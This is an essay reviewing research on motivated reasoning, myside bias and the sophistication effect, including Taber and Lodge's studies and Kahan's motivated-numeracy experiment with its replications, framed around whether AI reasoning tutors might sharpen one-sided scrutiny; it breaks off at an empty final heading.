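# Can AI critical-thinking tutors make people better at motivated reasoning?

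## How better reasoning skills can make a person less fair

Critical thinking means judging whether the reasons for a claim support it. Courses often teach people to recognise fallacies, which are faulty but often persuasive types of argument, such as attacking the speaker instead of the claim. Developers have begun to build AI systems that teach the same skill, and anyone with a chatbot can ask it to find the weak points in something they have read.

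A long-standing worry about teaching critical thinking is that people who learn to find flaws may look for them mainly in arguments they already dislike. They will make fewer mistakes about individual arguments than before, but may still end up with a more lopsided view of the issue.

### The terms

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished two kinds of goal: people with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember her past successes more readily than her failures and sincerely conclude that her prospects are excellent. Both goals are motives, but Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns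 in Motivated Reasoning*, note that researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal is stronger.

People cannot simply believe what they like. According to Kunda, they try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they can't, they often have to accept the unwelcome conclusion. A course in fallacies gives people more ways to find fault with an unwelcome argument, so they can reject one they might otherwise have had to accept.

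Myside bias is favouring one's own position when finding, producing or judging arguments. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) applies the term to how people evaluate evidence, generate it and test hypotheses. For example, a tenant asked to list reasons for and against a rent freeze may write seven for and one against.

Myside bias is a pattern of reasoning that can come from what people already believe or from what they want to be true. A gardener who has always thought cheap compost useless may show this bias by dismissing a well-run trial in which the compost worked, even though she would be delighted to save the money. In politics, the two causes are much harder to separate because, as Hutmacher and colleagues point out, what people want to be true is usually also what they believe.

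*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) defines selective scrutiny as analysing the evidence against one's beliefs while accepting the evidence that confirms them. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Nesov, PeerInfinity and Grognor describe much the same habit, which they call motivated skepticism, as being more sceptical of claims one dislikes than of claims one likes. For example, a shop manager might recheck the sums only in months when the takings come out below target. Every error he finds is real, but most of the errors he leaves in the books make his results look better than they were.

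Belief bias is judging whether an argument is valid by whether its conclusion seems true, and people can do this even when they have no stake in the conclusion. An argument is valid when its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All nurses are hospital staff; some hospital staff work nights; so some nurses work nights" sounds valid but isn't, because the premises could be true even if all the night staff were porters. The flaw is easier to see in "all cats are animals; some animals bark; so some cats bark", which has the same form.

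The sophistication effect is the claim that more knowledgeable or skilled people show more motivated reasoning. The term comes from *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, by the political scientists Taber and Lodge (2006), who applied it to political knowledge. In their account, well-informed people are better equipped to argue against facts and arguments they dislike. Similarly, an accountant quarrelling with her brother over an inheritance might find six problems in his valuation of the house without thinking to look for any in her own. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, on the site Read the Sequences, extends the concern to knowledge of biases.

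### What counts as an AI reasoning tutor

An AI reasoning tutor is an AI system that teaches or coaches reasoning. Some tutors give lessons, with explanations and exercises on skills such as recognising a false dilemma. Some ask questions that require the learner to state a reason and then defend it. Others criticise an argument on request, as a general-purpose chatbot does when a user pastes in a newspaper column and asks what is wrong with it. One system can do several of these things. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LFTutor, a system built on large language models that teaches laypeople about fallacies through Socratic questioning, which leads learners to reflect on their own reasoning.

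Scrutiny can become selective in a different way with each kind of tutoring. After a lesson, the learner decides which arguments to use the new skill on. In a dialogue, what gets scrutinized depends largely on which of the learner's claims the system questions. When learners ask for criticism, they choose what to submit, so the checking can be one-sided even if every criticism is correct.

### Ten arguments on each side

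Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars, and people disagree about whether the closure would raise the shops' takings. There are ten arguments that it would and ten that it would not. Each seems strong enough to double the odds for its side, but five on each side are flawed and should not change the odds at all. For simplicity, assume that the arguments are independent and that no reader ever rejects a sound one.

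Odds of 8 to 1 mean that a claim is eight times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. A reader who starts at even odds doubles them for each argument she accepts for the claim and halves them for each one she accepts against it. After accepting *m* arguments for and *n* against, she ends at odds of 2^(*m*−*n*) to 1. The five sound arguments on each side cancel out, so the odds should stay at 2^0 to 1, or even.

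Suppose a café owner has no opinion on whether the closure would bring in customers but very much hopes it would. The table compares what happens when she has no training, when she uses training selectively, and when she uses it fairly.

| Reader | Flaws caught on her own side | Flaws caught on the opposing side | Arguments accepted, own against opposing | Flawed arguments accepted | Final odds for her side |
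|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9 against 9 | 8 | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Trained, selective | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 9 against 6 | 5 | 8 to 1 (about 89%) |
| Trained, fair | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 6 against 6 | 2 | 1 to 1 (50%) |

After selective training, she accepts five flawed arguments instead of eight, so her score on a test that asked her to sort all twenty into sound and flawed would rise from 12 to 15. But her belief about the high street has gone from correct to badly overconfident. The Brier score can measure this damage. It is the squared gap between the probability a person states and what happens (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. If both outcomes are equally likely, someone who says 50% can expect a score of 0.25, while someone who says 89% can expect about 0.40.

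Both results depend on how many flaws she catches on each side. Her sorting accuracy depends on the total, while her final odds depend on how many more flaws she catches on the opposing side than on her own. She catches four on the opposing side and one on her own, a difference of three, so her odds are 2^3 to 1, or 8 to 1. A course can raise both the total and the difference. A taxi driver who takes the same course while hoping for the opposite answer ends at 8 to 1 the other way. The two agreed before their lessons, but after reading the same twenty arguments, one gives the closure an 89% chance of helping the shops and the other gives it 11%.

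The untrained café owner had the same hopes all along, so her fairness was quite possibly unintentional. She may have spent longer on the opposing arguments even then, but without finding their flaws, because she did not know what a flaw looked like. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two ways motives might affect thinking. People may think harder about unwelcome information, or they may apply different rules to it. Training would make either more effective.

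The untrained reader also arrives at even odds partly by luck, because her mistakes happen to cancel. If eight of the ten opposing arguments were flawed and only two of her own, the right odds would be 64 to 1 in her favour, but an untrained reader who caught one flaw per side would still end up with even odds. A selective reader who caught six opposing flaws and none of her own would accept ten arguments against four and arrive at exactly 64 to 1, because she happened to hope for the better-supported side. A correct final belief is therefore poor evidence of fairness, and so is rejecting an equal number of arguments from each side. Even-handedness means applying the same standard to arguments on both sides, so a fair reader will reject more arguments from the side that has more bad ones.

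### Whether selective checking is a mistake

In the original example, after catching one flaw on each side, the selective reader finds three more among the opposing arguments. Her odds go to 2 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 8 to 1. Each rejection corrects a real error about an argument but moves her further from the right answer about the street.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends the individual steps. He imagines Socrates giving Cebes an argument that human beings have immortal souls, which Cebes does not believe. Cebes might reason that because the conclusion is false, the argument must be faulty somewhere, which Kelly regards as generally illegitimate. Or his disbelief might lead him to go through the argument with unusual care and find that one of its words changes meaning halfway. In that case, his disbelief only explains why he looked.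 His reason for rejecting the argument is the flaw, which is as good a reason for him as it would be for someone who wanted the argument to succeed.

Kelly makes a parallel point about explanations. Suppose takings rose in another town after it closed its high street. A supporter of closure accepts this as confirmation and looks no further, while an opponent looks for another cause and finds that a railway station opened there the same year. The opponent is now right to give the figures less weight, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which rival explanations a person knows about. Training in reasoning presumably also makes people better at thinking of rival explanations, and they can be just as selective about when they look for them.

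Kelly treats the amount of effort to put into examining an argument as a practical matter, and he notes that scientists reasonably give more attention to anomalies than to results their theories already explain. But he adds that people who know their habits have skewed the evidence they end up with should hold the favoured beliefs less confidently. The café owner could make this correction with simple arithmetic if she knew what share of the flaws she finds on each side. If she finds four-fifths of the flaws in opposing arguments and has found four, there are probably five. If she finds one-fifth of the flaws on her own side and has found one, there are probably five there too, so she should go back to even odds. Hardly anyone knows such figures about themselves, and according to Kunda, people do not notice that their goals are shaping the search.

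Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, thinks Kelly concedes too much. He compares looking for a flaw with looking for a word that completes a row of letters and blanks. Finding a word settles the question, but if you don't find one, you can't tell whether there was no word or you missed it, so your confidence that there is one should fall only a little. Likewise, finding a flaw changes a person's opinion a lot, while failing to find one moves it slightly the other way. Over many searches, their beliefs drift, on average, away from the side they scrutinize. Dorst argues that this can happen to a rational person who knows it is happening, because each check is still expected to improve accuracy. He grants, though, that someone choosing a policy for their whole life would expect more accurate beliefs from not checking selectively. Kelly and Dorst disagree about whether to blame the thinker,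 but this may matter less to a teacher, because neither thinks that a long habit of one-sided checking leaves a person with a representative picture of the evidence.

Theorists also disagree about whether fairness is part of critical thinking. Richard Paul, an influential theorist in the field, distinguished a weak form of critical thinking from a strong one and held that good reasoning involves a personal commitment to fair-mindedness. Mitchell (2022), in *On the Invidious Distinction Between Weak and Strong Critical Thinking*, objects that this conflates understanding another person's view with caring about that person. Someone may study an opponent's position closely in order to beat or swindle him. Mitchell seems right about this, so teachers cannot assume that students who learn the skill will also become fair. Still, even-handedness in the sense used above does not require goodwill.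 A barrister may argue only one side in court, but to advise her client whether to settle, she needs to know how strong that side is, so she has to look for its flaws as hard as the other side will.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about this problem often confuse three claims: that skilled people are more biased, that training makes people more biased, and that training improves accuracy but leaves the bias in place. To test any of them, a researcher needs equally good arguments on both sides, because rejecting more of the opposing arguments isn't bias if they are worse. The researcher can then measure how much more strictly people judge one side than the other. To attribute this difference to motivated reasoning, the researcher must also separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already believed, which Hutmacher and colleagues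 list among the field's unsolved problems.

The sophistication effect is the claim that skilled people are more biased. It compares people as they are, so even if bias rises with skill or knowledge, the skill may not be the cause. People who care intensely about politics read more about it and also have more to defend, so strong feeling could produce both the knowledge and the bias. Taber and Lodge measured their participants' sophistication rather than assigning it, which is one reason they describe their design as a quasi-experiment.

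To test whether training makes people more biased, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive it or not, then see whether the gap between the number of flaws they catch on each side grew more in the trained group. The high-street example illustrates such an increase, with the café owner's gap growing from zero (one flaw caught on each side) to three (four against one). Better marks on exercises about neutral topics don't show whether bias has changed, because nobody has a side in those exercises.

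Suppose instead that a reader catches two flaws in the opposing side's arguments and one in her own side's before a course, and four and three after it. She now catches seven flaws rather than three, but her odds are still 2 to 1 (nine arguments against eight before the course, seven against six after it). The training has improved her accuracy but left her bias in place. Showing this also takes a randomised experiment, and a fairly large one, because the researcher has to establish that the gap stayed about the same. A small study that detects no change in the gap could have missed a substantial one.

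One of these claims can hold without the others. Skilled people might be more biased only because partisans are more likely to become skilled, in which case a course given to everybody could be harmless. Or a course might do harm in its first weeks that experienced reasoners have outgrown. Whether a course appears to widen the gap can also depend on the measure. If a reader catches two flaws in opposing arguments and one in her own side's before training, and four and two afterwards, the ratio stays at two to one but the difference grows from one flaw to two.

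## Politically informed people and arguments against their side

Taber and Lodge tested the sophistication effect on students in introductory political science courses at Stony Brook University in New York, who took part for course credit. They ran two studies with nearly the same design, with 126 students in the first and 136 in the second. Both covered gun control and affirmative action, the policy of favouring under-represented groups in areas such as university admissions.

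They made six predictions. People would rate arguments for their own side as stronger (a prior attitude effect), put more time and effort into attacking opposing arguments (disconfirmation bias), and read mostly their own side's arguments when they could choose (confirmation bias). Their attitudes would become more extreme even if they had read a balanced set of arguments (attitude polarization). The last two predictions were that these effects would be strongest in people with the strongest attitudes and in people who knew the most about politics.

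### What the students did

Each student did a reading task on one issue and a rating task on the other. In the reading task, sixteen arguments were hidden behind buttons on a screen. Each row was labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns, and the students knew where each group stood. They could open eight arguments, so they could read four from each side or all eight from one.

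In the rating task, students scored eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. Taber and Lodge took the arguments from the publications of real parties and interest groups, then edited them to similar length and complexity. On average, students rated the eight arguments on each issue about equally strong, so weaker arguments are unlikely to explain why partisans gave the other side lower scores. Students in the second study also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. In both tasks, Taber and Lodge asked students to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students.

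Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge with 17 factual questions, such as what proportion of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. They compared the top third of scorers with the bottom third.

### What the best informed did differently

The table shows how closely students' attitudes predicted their ratings and their choice of reading. All measures run from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 means attitudes made no difference. A reading slope of 0.78 means going from complete opposition to complete support raised the share of supporting arguments a student opened by 78 percentage points.

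| Study and issue | Rating slope, least informed | Rating slope, best informed | Reading slope, least informed | Reading slope, best informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, affirmative action | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| First, gun control | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Second, affirmative action | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Second, gun control | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

The reading results are more consistent than the ratings. Well-informed students picked like-minded sources 70–75% of the time, and the difference between the best-informed and least-informed thirds was statistically significant for both issues in both studies. In the ratings, the difference was clear for affirmative action but marginal for gun control in the second study. It was absent for gun control in the first study, where the least informed students were as one-sided as the best informed. Each third contained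 only about 17 to 24 people, so the individual slopes are rough estimates.

Students in general spent only a second or two longer on opposing arguments than on friendly ones, but those who were well informed or felt strongly spent 25–50% longer. Their written thoughts suggest they used the time to argue back. Students wrote far more comments about opposing arguments than about friendly ones, and almost all the comments about opposing arguments were hostile. This contrast was sharper among the well informed.

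To test for polarization, Taber and Lodge compared students' attitudes before and after each task. Well-informed students became about 27% more extreme on average after rating the affirmative action arguments. They also became more extreme on gun control, but those results were significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. Attitudes also polarized among students whose ratings or reading had been most one-sided, but not among the least one-sided.

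The least informed students held attitudes just as extreme as the others'. Taber and Lodge therefore reject the idea that ignorance makes people fair, and think these students showed less bias because they lacked the motivation and the ability to defend their views. The untrained café owner was even-handed for much the same reason.

The 17 questions measured political knowledge. Someone can know how a veto works without being able to recognise a false dilemma, and vice versa. No one in either study received training, so neither tests the effect of a course.

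### Yudkowsky's warning to teachers

In April 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky used these findings to warn about teaching people the psychology of bias. His essay, on Read the Sequences, lists the six predictions as confirmed and argues that knowing about biases, like knowing about politics, gives people more ways to argue against whatever they don't want to believe.

The evidence for that step is anecdotal. Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts say they are 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He quickly added that she should apply this to herself as well, and she replied that she would use it all the time. An acquaintance who had learned about overconfidence said experts were wrong too often to be trusted, then made a shaky extrapolation of his own. Yudkowsky also told him about disconfirmation bias and how clever people argue themselves into error. The next time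 they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being a sophisticated arguer, without pointing to a flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky calls this a fully general counterargument because it works equally well against any argument.

His advice to teachers is about the order of topics. Before mentioning overconfidence, he now always tries to explain disconfirmation bias, motivated scepticism and how intelligence can help people defend bad arguments. In one talk, he introduced the subject with a couple of well-known mistakes about probability, then spent thirty minutes on these dangers because listeners who got interested might never hear the warning anywhere else.

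The essay does not test this advice, and its last anecdote counts against it. In that anecdote, a man who had just heard the warning that is supposed to protect people used it to dismiss Yudkowsky as a sophisticated arguer. The stories show that people can misuse what they learn about bias, but not how often they do so or whether they would have been fairer without the lesson. Later experiments have tested such warnings directly, including warnings about the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others but not in oneself.

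### When doubting the other side is reasonable

The main objection to Taber and Lodge's interpretation is that someone with good reason for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it. Suppose two teachers, Amina and Joe, disagree about whether free school breakfasts raise pupils' marks. Neither has a preference about the answer. Amina has seen breakfasts work at one school and thinks it 75% likely that they work in general, while Joe has seen them fail at another and puts the chance at 25%. Then a new study reports that they work.

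Both teachers assume that two-thirds of such studies are sound and always get the right answer, while the rest are flawed and right only half the time. Suppose there are twelve studies, eight of them sound. Given what she believes, Amina expects six of the sound studies to favour breakfasts, and two of the four flawed ones to do so by luck. Six of the eight favourable studies are therefore sound, so she gives this one a 75% chance of being sound. Joe expects only two of the sound studies to favour breakfasts, along with two of the flawed ones, so he gives this study a 50% chance. In general, if *s* is the share of sound studies and *p* is the reader's prior probability for the reported result, the chance that the study is sound is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)/2).

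If the study had reported the opposite, the two ratings would have been reversed. Each teacher therefore rates a study 25 points higher when it agrees with them, which is a prior attitude effect with no motive behind it. Joe also has more reason to look for a flaw, because he thinks the chance of finding one is 50% and Amina thinks it is 25%. That would explain the extra reading time.

Firmer beliefs widen the gap between Amina's and Joe's ratings. If Amina started at 90% and Joe at 10%, they would rate the study at about 78% and 29%. Politically informed people may well have firmer beliefs because they have seen more evidence, so they could show a sophistication effect while reasoning honestly.

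However, this kind of doubt cannot make the teachers polarize. If breakfasts work, the report is five times as likely as it would be if they don't, so both teachers multiply their odds by five. Amina moves from 75% to about 94%, and Joe moves from 25% to about 63%. After an equally good study with the opposite result, they would divide their odds by five and return to where they began. To drift further apart on balanced evidence, they would need to do something more, such as the one-sided search for flaws that Kelly and Dorst discuss.

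Taber and Lodge anticipated much of this. They grant that carefully formed attitudes deserve weight, and that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. In their view, scepticism becomes bias when it unreasonably resists change, and especially when it leads people to avoid information. They also find it hard to see how polarization could be acceptable, since it means two sides move apart after reading the same thing. But they doubt that experiments can settle where reasonable scepticism ends.

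### Designs that separate motives from prior beliefs

*Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, 2019) reviews 51 studies in which experimenters gave liberals and conservatives virtually identical information but varied its political implications. Both groups judged the information more favourably when it suited their politics.

Amina and Joe would have behaved the same way, though, if the experimenter had switched the result of the breakfast study. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this kind of objection to two standard designs. In what they call Outcome Switching, the same methods lead to a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In Party Cues, the same information comes with an endorsement from the participant's own party or the opposing one. Either design can isolate motives only if the switch affects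 reasoning through motives alone, a condition known as excludability. But switching the result also changes how well it fits a person's existing beliefs, and a party's endorsement is itself information to someone who trusts that party's judgment.

PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which researchers arranged essentially the same sentences into two incoherent arguments, one with a left-wing conclusion and the other with a right-wing one. Participants preferred the version that matched their politics. Careful readers should have rejected both, so this preference looks like a mistake rather than reasonable doubt. But belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable, could produce the same result even if participants had no motive to favor their side.

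Some researchers instead measure prior beliefs and control for them statistically. *Reasoning about climate change* reports that when researchers did this with beliefs about the climate, the correlation between cognitive sophistication and partisan bias disappeared. People who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before accepting it, did rely more on their prior beliefs. Relying on prior beliefs can be rational, but political motives could still play a part, because political identity may have shaped those beliefs.

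A cleaner method is to make both possible messages equally believable. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Thaler that does this. Participants guessed a number that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low, then received a message, possibly false, saying that the truth was above or below their guess. Since both were equally likely by their own estimate, they had no honest reason to trust one message more than the other. They still placed more trust in the messages they wanted to be true.

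To test for motivated reasoning with ordinary political information, Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received it. A rational person should reach the same belief from the same facts in any order. But a motive can distort how people take in a fact only if they already have the motive when they learn the fact. In the first study, participants learned which party's members supported a real ballot proposition either before or after they read reasons for or against it. An endorsement from their own party had more than twice the effect of a favourable reason, but seeing the endorsement first made no difference. If the researchers hadn't varied the order, they could easily have mistaken the endorsement's influence for motivated reasoning.

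The second study replaced party endorsements with an assignment to argue for or against a proposition. Participants who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Reading in order to argue seems to have made participants read less fairly, even though their side was assigned at random.

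Researchers can also create the motive directly. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome evidence when they had not been made to feel hostile. Those in whom Kim induced hostile feelings were more likely to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Because Kim assigned people to the groups at random, differences in prior belief are unlikely to explain the result, but hostility may change more about a person's thinking than which conclusion they want.

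### Attempts to repeat the result

The breakfast example could not explain polarization, so it matters whether that finding holds up. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) modelled two larger experiments on Taber and Lodge's. Velez, who trained at Stony Brook, writes in *The Fairest Test* that he wanted to give the theory the most generous test possible. He and Liu asked people to name a political position they cared about deeply, rather than choosing the issues for them. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments for and against that position.

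The first experiment, with 1,782 people in the analysis, found the same unequal scrutiny. About 9% of people's responses to arguments for their own side were dismissive, compared with 25% of responses to opposing arguments. But attitudes did not become stronger, even when the instructions encouraged people to think in terms of their existing beliefs. The second experiment, which measured attitudes a week before people read the arguments, also found no polarization, and people who read opposing arguments became slightly less certain. Many participants started near the top of the scales, which left little room for an increase.

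For later experiments, Velez and Liu developed measures that could record stronger responses and had the model write angry attacks on people's positions. In the fourth experiment, these attacks made people's views more extreme and made them more willing to defend those views. In the fifth, hostile arguments again made people's views more extreme but did not make them more willing to defend their position. Civil counterarguments did not polarize them.

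These experiments mostly concern polarization, but the third also bears on political knowledge. It compared people who read a forceful but civil rebuttal of their position with people who read an unrelated text. The rebuttal weakened attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Contrary to the sophistication effect, its effect was 0.43 points larger among the most politically knowledgeable third than among the least knowledgeable third. Velez and Liu found this difference in an exploratory analysis, and it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.048), so it is weak evidence that knowledge makes people more open-minded. Taber and Lodge's evidence that knowledge makes people less open-minded came from comparisons between groups of about twenty students.

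## Numerical skill and politically charged data

Taber and Lodge measured political knowledge, not reasoning skill. The best-known evidence that skill itself makes people more biased comes from an experiment on numeracy, meaning both the ability to use numbers and the habit of thinking them through. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed people a small table of results and asked which of two conclusions it supported. Only one was correct, so a wrong answer was a mistake, whereas a low rating for an opponent's argument might be a fair judgment.

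### The skin cream problem

Participants read about a fictional trial of a new cream for skin rashes. One group of patients used the cream for two weeks and another did not. Rashes can clear up or get worse on their own, so the second group shows what would have happened without treatment.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

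Were people who used the cream more likely to get better than those who didn't, or more likely to get worse?

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, where 223 patients got better and 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. This ignores the patients who didn't use the cream. Others look only at the first column, where 223 users got better compared with 107 non-users. But there were 298 users and only 128 non-users, so more users would have recovered even if the cream did nothing.

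The right comparison is between the proportions who got better. Among people who used the cream, 223 / (223 + 75), or about 74.8%, got better. Among those who didn't, the figure was 107 / (107 + 21), or about 83.6%. Users were almost nine percentage points less likely to get better, so the trial suggests the cream does harm.

Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version the cream helps, but someone using either shortcut would conclude that it does harm.

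### From skin cream to handguns

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about crime. The rows were cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns were the number of cities where crime fell or rose over the next year. Kahan and colleagues again swapped the headings for some participants, so the correct answer was either that the ban reduced crime, which would be expected to fit liberals' views, or that it increased crime, which would be expected to fit conservatives' views. Each person saw only one of the four versions.

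The polling company YouGov recruited 1,111 US adults for the experiment in spring 2013. They took a numeracy test of nine word problems and got an average of 3.7 right. Kahan and colleagues combined each participant's party and ideology into a single measure of political outlook.

The table was hard to read, and 59% of participants got it wrong, which is worse than chance. On the skin cream versions, participants in the top half for numeracy were right only 48% of the time, although those in the top tenth were right 75% of the time. On the handgun versions, the top tenth were right only 57% of the time.

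Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare partisans who got three numeracy questions right with partisans who got seven right. Low scorers were 25 percentage points more likely to read the handgun table correctly if the correct answer suited their politics. For high scorers, the gap was 45 points. The skin cream versions showed no meaningful partisan gap at either level.

The next table gives the model's estimates, in percentage points, of how much more accurate high scorers were than low scorers with the same politics.

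| | Correct answer suited their politics | Correct answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |

Numerate partisans were therefore more accurate than others overall and no worse at reading unwelcome results. Most of their advantage was on results they liked, and their advantage on unwelcome results was too small to distinguish from zero. After her selective training, the café owner similarly made fewer mistakes but had a wider gap. But Kahan and colleagues measured numeracy and did not teach it, so their experiment cannot show what a course would do. Their main estimate, that the partisan gap was 20 points wider among high scorers, was also imprecise. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

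### Kahan's explanation

Kahan and colleagues tested two explanations of why the public disagrees about scientific evidence. The first, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people understand the evidence poorly, which implies that partisan gaps should shrink as numeracy rises. The second, their own identity-protective cognition thesis, is that people disagree out of group loyalty. An ordinary person's opinion about handguns has practically no effect on crime, but someone who holds the wrong opinion can lose the trust of friends, or even lose work. It can therefore be rational for individuals to believe what their group believes, although everyone suffers if the whole country does the same.

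Numerate people have the same incentive as everyone else, plus a skill that most people lack, and the thesis predicts that they will use it "opportunistically". Suppose a numerate liberal sees the version in which the ban reduced crime. At a glance, the ban seems to have increased crime, which threatens her identity, so she works out the proportions and finds that it helped. In the opposite version, the ban seems at a glance to have worked, so she stops there and gets the answer wrong. A less numerate liberal also gets the second version wrong, but she is less likely to find the welcome answer in the first, because it takes a calculation.

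Kahan and colleagues don't think people were simply ticking the answer their party would prefer. They argue that less numerate partisans would then have done just as well as numerate ones whenever that answer was correct.

Kahan found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, using evidence that contained no numbers (*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, 2013). He used the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. A typical question of this kind asks how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. The tempting answer is 7, but the right answer is 8. High scorers were more inclined than low scorers to credit evidence only when it suited their politics.

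The 2017 article concludes that teaching critical reasoning is immensely important but cannot be expected to end conflicts like the one over guns. As a remedy, it proposes keeping factual questions from becoming badges of group membership. Few factual questions become such badges; Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

### Where the motivation lies

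The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, accept this sequence of steps for the sake of argument and look for the motivated reasoning in it. By Kahan's definition, a motivated reasoner gives evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits their group. The liberal who feels threatened doesn't do this, because she calculates exactly as she would for the skin cream and gets the right answer. When the figures look welcome, she does no further reasoning that a motive could distort. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that she has a motivation to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning.

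They also notice a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often work out the proportions for the skin cream, although a rash doesn't threaten their identity. So the absence of a threat cannot be why they fail to calculate when a handgun table seems at first glance to support their views. Perhaps they are afraid of what they might find, but less numerate people could have the same fear. They also cannot be avoiding the calculation because they know the correct answer is unwelcome, since they would have to do the calculation to know that.

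This disagreement is partly about what "motivated reasoning" means. If it includes letting a preference decide when to stop checking, the liberal is doing it, and she is certainly scrutinising selectively. But the argument does weaken Kahan's case. If ordinary, correct calculation produces the wider gap among numerate people, the gap is not evidence that they distort what they read. A teacher who wanted to help this liberal would only need to correct her choice of when to use her method, because the method itself is sound.

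The gap may also be wider among skilled people because they rely more on what they already believe, as Amina and Joe did, rather than because of group loyalty. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) suggest this explanation in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*.

One of Kahan's own results suggests that expectations matter. Participants with average politics and numeracy were 26 points more accurate when the correct answer was that crime had risen. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to fail. If so, that expectation could hardly have signaled membership in one party.

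### Repeating the experiment

In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 3,000 participants, after recording their predictions and planned analysis. They found no general tendency for the partisan gap to grow with numeracy, according to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024).

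In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) recruited British and Dutch participants through an online platform and replaced the handgun ban with a stricter entry policy for immigrants. The data showed that the policy had either reduced or increased radicalisation. Participants were right only 43% of the time. Those with more egalitarian or collectivist values were less accurate when the data showed that the policy had reduced radicalisation. But this bias was not significantly larger among more numerate people (*p* = 0.72 on one measure of values and 0.87 on the other). Connor and colleagues could afford only 746 participants instead of the 1,600 they had planned, so they could have missed a small difference.

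Kahan has suggested that failures like these may come from small samples of people who are not typical of the US public. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a panel that recruits Americans by random sampling. One of the original authors confirmed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The tables used the same numbers as Kahan's.

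People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate overall, and their advantage was almost the same for welcome and unwelcome results (estimates of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the gap was larger among the less numerate half of participants, who were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them. The more numerate half had a gap of only 2 points, which was not statistically significant. With fewer than 500 people per topic, this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). So could the result on taxation, the only topic where the results resembled Kahan's (*p* = 0.069).

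Stagnaro and colleagues also asked people for their views on the topic before showing them the table. Controlling for these views reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs about the topic do not seem to explain most of the bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand had suggested that more numerate people might rely more on their prior beliefs, but they did not.

Yu and Opfer got a different answer on that last point. They tested 1,000 Americans on the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk and, like the others, found no reliable sign that numeracy widened the gap between liberals and conservatives. But when they looked at whether the table matched each person's prior attitude, numeracy did increase the bias. This held for the skin cream as well as for handguns, although political outlook was unrelated to people's opinions about the cream. Yu and Opfer suggest that numerate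 people may be generally overconfident.

However, the evidence for this is shaky. Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance, and when the correct answer was that the cream reduced rashes, more numerate participants did worse than less numerate ones. Neither account easily explains this result, since the problem was not political and required exactly the skill the numeracy test measures.

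### Making people look again

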